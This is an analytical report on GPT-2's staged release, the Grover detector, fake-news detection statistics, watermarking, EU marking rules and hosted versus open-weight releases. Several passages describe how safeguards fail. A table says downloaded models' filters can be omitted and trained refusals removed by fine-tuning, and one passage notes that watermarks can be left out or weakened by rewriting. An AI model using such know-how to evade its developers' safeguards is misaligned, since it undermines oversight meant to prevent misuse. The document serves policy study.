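OpenAI listed the Cornell study first among the findings in its November announcement. It said it was more inclined to release the full model because that model's text was only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter model's.

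In August, OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from Cornell's research. It reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, and said that results like this made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. It released the next model in the same post. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be worryingly convincing and still be hardly more convincing than the one before. But OpenAI released a larger model after each conclusion.

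Comparing each model only with the one before it can also justify a large total change. The last step added 0.19 points on Cornell's ten-point scale, but the step before had added 0.65, so the full model was 0.84 points above the one released in May. If OpenAI had trained more models of intermediate size, it could have gained the same 0.84 points in five steps of about 0.17, each smaller than the increase it considered low. Someone applying the test this way would never find a reason to stop. Cornell didn't score the smallest model, so nobody knows how large the total increase since February was.

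By November, the 774-million-parameter model was already public and OpenAI could not recall it. Anyone who wanted to forge news could use that model whatever OpenAI decided, so the decision could only affect the extra 0.19 points. This is the right way to assess a single decision, but every release makes the next one seem less risky, so the risk has to be considered early. The August release deserved the closest examination, but the scores that would have shown how large its effect was did not exist yet. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain reported them in October.

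OpenAI had better grounds for the November release. The Brown students' copy had been available since August, and other groups had also released models larger than GPT-2 by then. Withholding the original would have inconvenienced honest researchers and hardly anyone else. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy no longer worked, because motivated people could replicate the results from what OpenAI had already published.

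OpenAI said it also wanted to complete the staged release so that other developers would have a full example to learn from. That is a reasonable aim for an experiment in publishing, but it gave OpenAI a motive for releasing the model that was unrelated to whether it was safe.

### The dispute over withholding

Some researchers called the February warning a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, which is why so many stories appeared on 14 February. The Next Web, which found GPT-2 neither exciting nor frightening, still considered the embargo normal practice. OpenAI had also let a few journalists use the full model, and one resulting headline included the phrase "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that academics had not been given the same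 access and that OpenAI had published no risk assessment beyond a list of bullet points.

OpenAI may have both wanted attention and been sincerely worried, and nothing it has published shows which mattered more. But if it wanted an informed discussion, it was a mistake to give reporters the model before anyone who could properly test the company's claims.

EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, someone who discovers a flaw tells the company that makes the software and keeps quiet until the company has fixed it. No company could fix the public's vulnerability to fake news, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publishing. Howard made a similar comparison, but he thought that even a couple of months' warning would help people prepare, and he didn't want it to become normal for developers to release powerful tools without warning. The comparison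 justifies a short delay, provided somebody uses the time to build defences.

Others worried that withholding the model would harm research. Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued in its article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that the field had advanced quickly because people could build on each other's code and check each other's claims. People would believe OpenAI's results anyway because of its reputation, but a less honest laboratory could use the same excuse to avoid scrutiny. EFF feared that large companies, which already had commercial reasons to keep their research secret, would now have a respectable reason as well. Leahy, a capable student, could not reproduce the published results from the published description, which shows that the concern about research was justified.

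Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, thought that OpenAI had exaggerated how special its model was. He considered GPT-2 good but ordinary work that any of dozens of strong laboratories might match within a month or two, and asked what withholding it could achieve. He was right that others could build such a model, and by August the chipmaker Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters. But the first public copy took six months rather than two, partly because other groups also withheld models. Grover's developers initially kept back their larger versions, the software company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models, and the start-up AI21 published only a version the size of OpenAI's May release.

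Zhang also thought the danger was overstated. He noted a contradiction in OpenAI's example story about unicorns, which says the animals are named after their distinctive horn but also that they have four horns. More fundamentally, he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know about Photoshop will doubt a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear, whereas knowing about nuclear fallout doesn't protect anyone from it. He argued that the best defence against a deceptive technology is to make sure everyone has seen what it can do.

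The comparison with Photoshop is weaker for text. People once trusted photographs because they seemed impossible to fake, so learning otherwise changed how people looked at them. But people have always known that writing can be false. GPT-2 mainly made false text easier to produce in quantity, and public awareness does less to counter that.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made this point in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang in the same magazine. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Somebody had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with fake comments in favour of ending its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, and people noticed because the wording was almost identical. A language model could word each comment differently. Zelikman admitted that the governments and corporations with the most to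 gain could build their own models, and that OpenAI's decision would probably hold for only a few months.

He supported it anyway, because he thought the field should practice handling risky releases on a case where little was at stake. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made a similar argument in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Clark believed that developers of far more capable systems would need past examples to guide them, and that OpenAI had to create some because none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging had done little good for a model so easy to copy but might be useful as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped build Grover and had staged its release, approved of the gradual process but doubted that it needed so much fanfare.

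The two sides disagreed less than their headlines suggest. Zhang accepted that a developer might briefly delay releasing a particularly deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was that deceptive. In February, OpenAI could have met most of the objections by promising to release the model within the year and giving more academics access in the meantime.

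The best defence of OpenAI's staged release is that it served as practice. But a fire drill works because everyone knows it is a drill, whereas OpenAI presented GPT-2 as a real danger. People who later decided that it had been harmless therefore had some reason to discount the next warning.

### What nine months bought

The public could not download the full model for about six months. Anyone could then download the Brown students' copy, though OpenAI withheld its own version for nearly three more months.

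OpenAI and its partners used the time between releases for research that might not otherwise have happened. The Cornell study measured a danger that OpenAI had only speculated about in February, and CTEC's study was an early test of automated extremist propaganda. OpenAI built a detector and published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting so that others could build their own. Publishing the samples was one of its better decisions because it let outsiders study what the largest models wrote, at little obvious risk, while OpenAI withheld the models themselves.

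OpenAI also hoped to give the public time to become more sceptical, but there is little sign that this happened. The Cornell readers' comments suggest that few people yet thought of a machine as a possible author, and those who had heard of GPT-2 could do little except distrust everything slightly more.

The effect on other developers was greater. Within nine months, several laboratories had tried holding back a large language model, which had once been unusual, and OpenAI had published a contract that others could adapt. Some researchers had to wait for the model or build their own copies, as the students in Munich and at Brown did. On balance the delay seems to have been worth it, because the inconvenience to researchers was temporary and the field learned something about how to run a release, though not much about whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

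OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse", and people on both sides have made too much of this. To critics it suggested that the danger had been imaginary, while OpenAI treated it as a reason to continue. How much the finding shows depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse if it occurred. Suppose there was a 20% chance that some government was using GPT-2 for propaganda, and a 5% chance that monitoring forums would reveal it if so. Finding nothing would then lower the 20% to about 19%. For a group of careless amateurs whom the monitoring had an 80% chance of catching, finding nothing would lower 20% to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI could reasonably become less worried about amateurs while learning almost nothing about governments.

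The finding was also weak evidence about the full version of GPT-2, because the public had only the smaller models for most of the nine months. OpenAI had withheld the full version because it considered the smaller ones less dangerous. If nobody misused the smaller models, that could mean that GPT-2 was harmless, that those models were too weak to be worth misusing, or that people needed more than a few months to build something. OpenAI might also have failed to recognise misuse. After two years of running later models on its own servers, where it could see what people asked for, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

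*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, compared the decision to a financial bet, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose money by getting the timing wrong. By then, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution". It attributed this caution to an old belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all mental work, would arrive in a sudden leap, so developers could prepare only by treating weaker systems as if they were dangerous. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, said that no part of the decision was based on that belief. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses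 the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Brundage considered the release an early example of the company's current approach of releasing systems, learning from how people use them and adjusting.

The 2019 documents support Brundage more than OpenAI, but not completely. The February announcement named specific harms, such as fake news and spam, and didn't mention a sudden leap to AGI. But Clark said in August that the release was practice for AGI. And Brundage's description of a model released in steps, with lessons at each one, fits what OpenAI did from May onwards better than what it announced in February.

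Brundage's larger objection was to the standard of proof he thought OpenAI was now setting. Under that standard, a developer would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before withholding anything. Nobody could have met it for GPT-2 in 2019, even if the model was dangerous, because nobody could observe the people most capable of misusing it.

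## Grover and the argument that releasing a generator helps detection

While OpenAI was withholding the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI argued that developers should make such models available. They had built Grover, which writes a news article to fit a chosen outlet, date and headline. They reported that Grover could also distinguish its own articles from real news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors (programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text). If the best generator is also the best detector, a developer who withholds it prevents others from using the best defence.

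### The case for publishing

Zellers and colleagues argued for releasing Grover partly because it was cheap to build. They put the cost of collecting its training text at $10,000 and of training the largest version at $25,000. The second figure covers 256 processor cores for two weeks at $0.30 per core per hour. A government could easily spend more and build a stronger generator, they argued, so withholding Grover would mostly hinder people trying to defend against machine-written fake news.

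Rowan Zellers, then a doctoral student, gave two further reasons for the release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought Grover was too limited to do much damage, because a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep its articles on message. He also thought researchers needed the weights, both to study how forgers might use the model and to fine-tune better detectors. He argued that letting researchers query the model without seeing its weights would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder their work.

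These reasons are in tension. If Grover was too weak to be dangerous, there was little need to detect its articles, and Zellers expected serious forgers to train bigger models. His case therefore depends on whether publishing a weak generator helps people detect text from a stronger one.

In June 2019 the team published Grover's code and the weights of the two smaller versions. It shared the largest version with more than 30 research teams after vetting the applicants. Zellers called this vetting process far from ideal because it took a lot of time and his group had made up the rules alone. He suggested that peer reviewers could vote on such releases. In September the team dropped the application form and let anyone download the largest version, reasoning that other large models were public by then and that few people outside research would find this one useful.

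In practice, Grover's release was also staged, though it took less than four months, compared with nine for OpenAI's, and the team had said from the start that it planned to publish. Yejin Choi, who led the project, told GeekWire that "we have to be one step ahead of potential misuse". But publishing also helped people who wanted a generator, such as the Brown University students who adapted Grover's code to copy GPT-2.

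### What the 92% figure measured

Zellers and colleagues imagined a contest between a forger and a platform such as Facebook. The platform has unlimited real news but few examples of a particular forger's work, which come mainly from accounts it has caught and blocked. The researchers turned Grover into a detector by adding a marker to the end of each article and training a small extra layer to classify the article as "human" or "machine" from the model's internal state at that point. They trained it on 10,000 articles, half real and half by Grover, and tested it on 8,000 others. They tested each detector with the sampling setting that made detection hardest for it.

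These are some of the results, in per cent. BERT is a Google model that reads text in both directions and isn't designed for writing:

| Detector | Parameters | Articles by the 1.5-billion Grover | By the 355-million Grover | By the 124-million Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
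| BERT | 340 million | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 |

The comparison of 92% with 73% overstates Grover's advantage because the detectors differed in size. The Grover that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, while no rival had more than 355 million. The Grover of the same size as the best rival scored 79.5%. The paper's summary gives the best rival's score as 73%, but its detailed results give 70.1% on articles generated by the largest Grover. Using the 70.1% figure, about 12 points of the 21.5-point gap came from using a bigger detector and about 9 from using Grover.

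In an easier test, the detector was given a real and a generated article with the same headline and had to pick the generated one. The largest Grover was right 98.8% of the time. But a platform rarely has a true version of the story for comparison, especially if the event never happened.

### Why detection worked

Grover chose words by top-p sampling, which discards the least likely options for each word. People sometimes use those unlikely words, so a program can detect Grover's text by their absence. With p at 0.96, the discarded words have a combined probability of about 4%. If the model predicted human writing perfectly, a person would use one of them about once every 25 words, or 20 times in a 500-word article.

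If word choices were independent, the chance that every word of a 500-word human text fell inside the top 96% would be 0.96⁵⁰⁰, or about one in a billion. For a 50-word text it would be 13%, which makes a post or a headline far harder to classify than an article. The exact figures mean little, because word choices are not independent and a formulaic weather report probably strays outside the top 96% less often than a column does.

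A detector can find the gap only if it can identify which words the generator discarded. The generator's own probabilities determine which words are discarded, and another model ranks the words differently. Zellers and colleagues thought this might explain why BERT detected poorly even after extra training on news.

Turning off the cut-off creates a different problem for the forger, because oddities accumulate as the article gets longer. A language model learns only from human text, so after it picks an odd word, it has to continue from a passage unlike those it learned from. Zellers and colleagues found that detection was hardest at a setting between the extremes, but a detector could still find traces there.

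Solaiman and colleagues described an experiment in which text from top-k sampling, which also discards unlikely words, was harder for readers to recognise as machine-written than text from looser methods, but easier for programs to detect. Discarding unlikely words removes the strange phrases that make readers suspicious, but leaves the text with a regularity that programs can detect.

### Testing the argument

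Grover was worse at detecting fake articles when the forger had a larger model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 79.5% on articles written by the largest version, and the 124-million-parameter version scored only 71.3%. Zellers expected the same mismatch in real life, with defenders using whatever model a university has published and a state using a larger one.

One of the paper's experiments supports publishing weaker generators. The researchers gave a detector between 16 and 256 articles by the largest Grover, to simulate a platform that had just begun to catch fake news from a new source. Trained on these alone, the detector was right about half the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers added articles by the 355-million-parameter version, accuracy rose to around 78%. So a weaker public model can help people detect articles by a stronger private one. However, the two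 models had the same design and were trained on the same news, and a foreign government's model would probably resemble Grover less.

OpenAI's results weaken the claim that defenders need the generator itself. Its researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words and isn't built to write articles, to recognise text by the largest GPT-2. It was about 95% accurate and did better than a GPT-2 model of similar size given the same task. Solaiman and colleagues noted that this partly contradicted the Grover findings. The 95% and Grover's 92% come from different tests, so they don't show which detector was better. But OpenAI's result does show that a developer can release a good detector without releasing a model that writes convincing fake text.

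RoBERTa still needed examples of GPT-2's writing to learn from, and OpenAI could supply those without releasing the model. But the examples have to be varied. OpenAI's detectors trained on top-k text were about 99% accurate on other top-k text, but only 50% to 53% accurate on text generated without a cut-off. Detectors trained on top-p text did much better across all the sampling methods. Researchers who have the weights can generate text with any settings, while a developer that publishes only samples has to guess which settings forgers will use.

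Fine-tuning caused the most trouble for detection. When the terrorism researchers at Middlebury ran text from their extremist versions of GPT-2 through Grover's online detector, it missed most of the text, though the sample was small. The project's own web page, *Grover* (2019), had warned that the detector might do worse in practice. The failure on fine-tuned text complicates the argument for release, because publishing a model's weights gives defenders examples to study but also lets strangers fine-tune the model to write text unlike those examples.

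The Middlebury team pointed out that even a poor detector can be useful if it almost never flags human writing. Suppose it catches only 2% of a network's machine-written articles and wrongly flags one human article in 10,000. If the network publishes 1,000 machine-written articles, the detector will flag about 20, while 1,000 human articles would have only about a one in ten chance of producing any flag. This is good evidence about the network, though not enough to judge a single article. Solaiman and colleagues also expected platforms to rely heavily on information other than the text, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

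Zellers and colleagues were right that defenders need to study what generators produce, and that secrecy would not stop a well-funded forger. Their case that defenders needed the weights was weaker, because samples, or hosted access that lets researchers generate their own, would have provided much of the benefit.

### What a flagged article tells you

A detector's accuracy on a test with equal numbers of human and machine articles is a poor guide to how far to trust it elsewhere. Suppose 1% of articles on a site are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. Out of 10,000 articles, 100 are machine-written, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human articles, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged articles, or 16%, are machine-written.

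The share depends on how common machine writing is and, above all, on how often the detector flags human writing by mistake:

| Detector | Flags that are correct if 1% of articles are machine-written | If 9% are |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 16% | 65% |
| Catches 97%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 66% | 95% |
| Catches 97%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 99% | 99.9% |

OpenAI did not think 95% was high enough for a detector to work by itself, and recommended combining it with human judgment and information about accounts. It published the detector anyway, but acknowledged that this would help people evade it.

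The 9% column is realistic for American newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from summer 2025 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as a mixture. The share was 9.3% at papers with circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

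The best commercial detectors now rarely label human writing as machine-written. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram's version 4.1 on 24 collections of documents, including news. It caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. Pangram researchers co-wrote both this study and the newspaper study, but independent tests also find few false positives.

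Small tests can overstate how reliable a detector is. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero both classified all 200 human texts correctly. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. On a site where 1% of articles were machine-written, about 60% of that detector's flags would be wrong, even if it caught every machine-written article.

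The error rate also depends on what counts as a flag. Both products have a "mixed" label for texts that seem partly machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, and the "AI" labels were rarely wrong. When "mixed" labels and GPTZero's less confident results also counted as flags, GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold.

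Detectors still miss a lot of text from models they were not trained on. Companies advertise accuracy above 99%, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists a claim of 99.98% on AI-generated text for an earlier version of Pangram. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, got very different results. They had 23 language models released since 2023 rewrite the abstracts of 4,000 older scientific papers, then trained detectors on some models and tested them on others. They set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

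A detector trained on the model it was judging typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually did well too, until a new generation arrived. They caught 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. The failures coincided with large changes in vocabulary. Four old detectors that anyone can download, including OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, each missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites.

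Keeping a separate detector for every model didn't solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model, and caught nearly all the AI-written text. But they also flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged fewer than 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram's version 3.3.2, since retired, flagged one human abstract in 5,000 but missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

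The task and the newer version of Pangram explain part of the difference from the study by Desai and colleagues. The abstracts were short, and the models were rewording facts that a scientist had supplied. Desai and colleagues found a similar weakness in the general-purpose models they tested. Six leading hosted models recognised at least 95% of texts that a machine had both planned and written, but only around 80% of texts that a machine had written or polished from a person's ideas. Four open-weight models recognised between 51% and 62% of the second kind. Much propaganda is probably of this second kind, since the people running a campaign usually know what they want to claim.

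The findings on Muse-Glimmer support Zellers and colleagues on one point. Detectors improve greatly once their makers have text from the new model, so it is useful to give those makers early access. That access could come before the public release and doesn't have to include the weights.

Desai and colleagues also tested a form of Grover's central idea, that models able to generate text can help detect it. They gave ordinary AI models a single text and asked whether a person or a machine had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched the 97% score of Pangram, a dedicated detector, with one false accusation in 9,687. On 812 news articles newer than any of the models, Gemini flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram classified as human, though their true authorship is uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol was almost as good and cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

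Strong generators do make strong detectors, as Zellers and colleagues said. Across 61 models, those that were better at other tasks were also better at detection. Recognising their own style did not seem to matter much. In a test on short stories, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both did better on GPT's stories than on Claude's. However, the best detectors were hosted models, which a defender can now rent without the weights being released. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94% on a smaller sample, compared with 83% for the best open-weight model.

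Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. If a newsroom uses a model like this to check for machine writing, someone could also use it to expose an anonymous human writer by changing the question slightly.

### Watermarks and signatures

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's text so that software can recognise it later. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the program slightly favours one of them. A person who doesn't have the key will use words from the favoured half about 50% of the time, or about 100 words in a 200-word text, give or take 7. If a text contains 130, the developer can be confident that the model wrote it, because fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach that number by chance.

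Watermarking is more reliable than ordinary detection because the developer chooses the pattern and can calculate the error rate. It works less well on short texts and on sentences that leave little choice of words, and rewriting the text can weaken the watermark. It also works only if the developer controls the program that picks the words, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may be able to leave the watermark out. Watermarks are therefore most useful for text from hosted models, whose developers can already watch for abuse.

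With signed provenance, honest publishers instead attach a record of where a file came from and sign it with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since. C2PA is the best-known standard for this. Loth and colleagues recommend it over asking readers to spot machine text, which their experiments suggest readers can't do.

A signature could expose a story that falsely claims to come from the BBC if readers' software checks for signatures and the BBC signs everything it publishes. Until most publishers do the same, a missing signature is very weak evidence that a story is fake. Copying and pasting text also removes its signature. Even a valid signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the story is true. The New York Times could have validly signed the article with the invented Poilievre quotation.

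### Europe's marking rules

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark the text, images, audio and video their AI systems generate in a way that software can read. The rule took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, and that deadline has now passed. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

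Uuk (2026) reported in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. Ball (2026) objected in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a company can fully obey the rule without the recipient learning anything, because only a detector can read the mark.

The Act separately requires anyone who uses AI to generate text on matters of public interest to disclose this visibly, as the law firm Cobalt explains. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper that checks its AI-written articles need not label them. Voluntary disclosure doesn't seem to achieve much. Russell and colleagues read 200 American newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

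The rules should make honest use of AI easier to trace. They will do much less about deliberate fake news, because a forger outside the EU can ignore the disclosure duty and use a model that doesn't mark its output. People may also come to assume that unmarked text was written by a person, which would make unmarked forgeries more believable.

### Machine-written and false are different things

Detectors, watermarks and AI labels all concern who or what wrote a text, and none of them checks its claims. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detectors relied on patterns in the wording, whereas a person can compare a story with what they know about the world. They also noted that some real news sites already published accurate articles generated from simple templates, and that Grover could easily imitate them.

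In 2019 a platform might reasonably have treated a news article as suspicious just because a machine wrote it. That no longer works, because newspapers now use AI for weather reports. Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated, about eight times the rate for articles labelled human, but most of the articles labelled AI-generated contained none.

There were far more human-written articles than AI-generated ones. If those rates held across the whole collection, every 10,000 articles would include about 215 AI-generated ones and about 450 human-written ones with such claims. A platform that removed every article labelled AI-generated would delete more than 300 that had no such claims and leave online about two-thirds of the articles that did.

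## Release choices since 2020: hosted access, open weights and risk thresholds

OpenAI eventually published every version of GPT-2, so the dispute over its release was mostly about timing. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and charged for access. Other developers have since published the weights of models far stronger than GPT-3, and the main disagreement now is about whether to publish weights at all. Fake news was first on OpenAI's list of concerns in 2019 but is now a minor consideration in that decision.

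### Selling access to GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API through which other companies' software could send text to GPT-3 and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for doing this instead of publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. GPT-3 was so expensive to run that hardly anyone except large companies could have used the weights. And if people found harmful uses for the model, OpenAI could restrict access, which it could no longer do with GPT-2.

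At first only approved customers could use GPT-3, and OpenAI reviewed each product before launch. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how the customer planned to deal with misuse and how open-ended the product was. A tool that writes long text on any subject is more useful for faking news than one that extracts keywords. Customers could make a product safer by, for example, having a person check the output or limiting the output's length or subject. OpenAI also said it would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for spam, deliberate deception or astroturfing.

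The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by pointing out that OpenAI was now selling the kind of program it had recently called dangerous. TechTalks, a technology blog, pointed to signs that OpenAI was becoming at least partly a product company. In September OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

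OpenAI had little evidence of immediate danger. Its researchers were still monitoring forums where people discuss disinformation and fraud. They had found less experimentation with language models than in early 2019, and no successful use of them. Outside analysts saw no change in how state-backed groups worked. But OpenAI expected abusers to become more interested once models were reliable enough to run unattended. If a program writes sensible posts 99% of the time, somebody still has to catch the other 1%, which limits how much a propagandist can publish.

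If that forecast was right, it made sense for OpenAI to withhold the weights, because it could still publish them later. Withholding them also made commercial sense, so the decision alone doesn't show which motive was stronger.

Hosting GPT-3 instead of publishing its weights also let OpenAI impose precautions and test them. OpenAI had capped the length of the model's output because earlier influence campaigns had used long misleading articles. After a trial of longer texts, it concluded that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking and that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The abuse it found included spam for dubious medical products.

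### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, made a general argument for this approach. He pointed out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer that hosts its model can let people use it without letting them copy it.

Hosted access allows two kinds of control. Use controls limit what people do with the model, and can be part of the software or the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want to build a diagnostic service. Modification controls stop people from retraining or copying the model to escape those limits.

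Withholding part of the information works badly by comparison. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either couldn't run it or found a substitute for the code online and had the complete chatbot. Shevlane thought GPT-2's staged release was similarly imprecise, because the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as at fake news.

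Fake news is hard to control even with structured access, because a service for local newspapers and a service for forgers may send identical requests. By contrast, a company that wants to sell medical diagnoses will usually have to say so. A developer that hosts its model can still look for patterns across requests. An account that asks for 300 versions of the same claim about a minister looks suspicious whether or not the claim is true.

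OpenAI soon relaxed its version of structured access. In 2021 it still discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3. By March 2022 it had ended the API's waiting list, and that November it launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had become more confident in its ability to detect misuse, which may be true. But as its business grew, it gave up reviewing each product in advance, which is a stricter control than monitoring a large number of users afterwards.

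Critics of hosted access usually object that it lets a few companies decide what everyone else may do with AI. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also doubted that publishing weights spreads power as widely as people assume, since it gives each user freedom to use the model but no say over what others do with it. He compared AI to handcuffs, which mainly help the police no matter how many people own a pair.

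The comparison works for surveillance software, but people without power also need tools for writing. If a Chinese model avoids criticizing China, someone who has its weights can try to retrain it to stop doing so, whereas someone using a hosted model can only switch to another.

Solaiman placed the options on a scale of six levels, using releases between 2018 and 2022:

| Level | Example | What outsiders get |
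|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | At most a description and test results |
| Staged | GPT-2 | Larger versions over time |
| Hosted | ChatGPT | A website or app |
| API | GPT-3 | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | The weights |
| Fully open | EleutherAI's GPT-J | The weights, training data, code and documentation |

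Staged release fits awkwardly in the table because it describes a timetable. People could download each version of GPT-2 as soon as OpenAI released it. Solaiman found that developers released models less openly after GPT-2, and that the models they kept closed were usually the larger ones, above about six billion parameters. Size is no longer a reliable guide, as companies now give away models more than a hundred times that size.

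### What a download removes

The first public alternatives to GPT-3 came from EleutherAI, a decentralised group of researchers who believed in openness. They published the GPT-Neo models and GPT-J along with their training data. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so OpenAI's decision kept the strongest model of its kind out of public hands for some time. It was less successful at keeping the details secret, because EleutherAI worked out the sizes of the models behind the API by sending them test questions.

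Meta tried a compromise in early 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models. Researchers could download the weights after filling in a form and accepting a licence that banned commercial use. Somebody soon leaked the files (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*), and people shared them on file-sharing networks. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about the release.

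Vetting people who receive weights gets less reliable as their number grows, because a single leak can make the weights public. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of passing the weights on. The chance of a leak is then 14% with 30 recipients, about the number of teams that first received the largest version of Grover, and more than 99% with 1,000.

Meta made its next models, Llama 2, available for anyone to download under a licence. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training them would cost about $6 million, from 3.3 million hours of computing at $1.80 an hour, whereas copying GPT-2 had cost about $50,000. A forger is much less likely to have $6 million, which weakens the argument critics made in 2019 that withholding a model was pointless because others could easily build their own. Withholding a large model can therefore be effective for longer, provided that nobody else gives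 away an equivalent, but several companies do.

Most of a developer's safeguards stop working once people have the file:

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | The developer can turn people away | Fails once somebody shares the file |
| Watching requests | The developer can see them all | The developer normally sees none |
| Withdrawing access | Takes effect immediately | Can stop new downloads from cooperative websites, but old copies still work |
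| Filters outside the model | Users have to get round them | Users can leave them out |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Users have to find wordings that avoid them | Users can also remove them by fine-tuning |
| Subjects left out of the training text | The model knows little about them | The same, until somebody adds them by fine-tuning |
| Terms of use | The developer can close an account | Hard to enforce |

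Leaving a subject out of the training text is the safeguard that holds up best once a model can be downloaded. It may be useful against biological weapons, because a model can be good at most things without information on how to grow a dangerous virus. It does not help against fake news, because forgers need a model that can write clearly and in the style of news articles, and most honest users need the same abilities.

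Many people run downloaded models on computers rented from specialised hosting companies, which know which models they are running and could still help developers monitor them. But a small model can run on a home computer instead. Hosted models lose some protection if the developer lets customers fine-tune them, since fine-tuning can weaken their refusals too.

Shevlane described experimental ways to protect weights on a user's own machine. One makes a model so sensitive that changing its weights ruins its performance, and another makes it work properly only with a secret key. He thought such protection would be hard to achieve. It would also remove much of the reason for publishing weights, which is to let people adapt them.

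### The marginal-risk test

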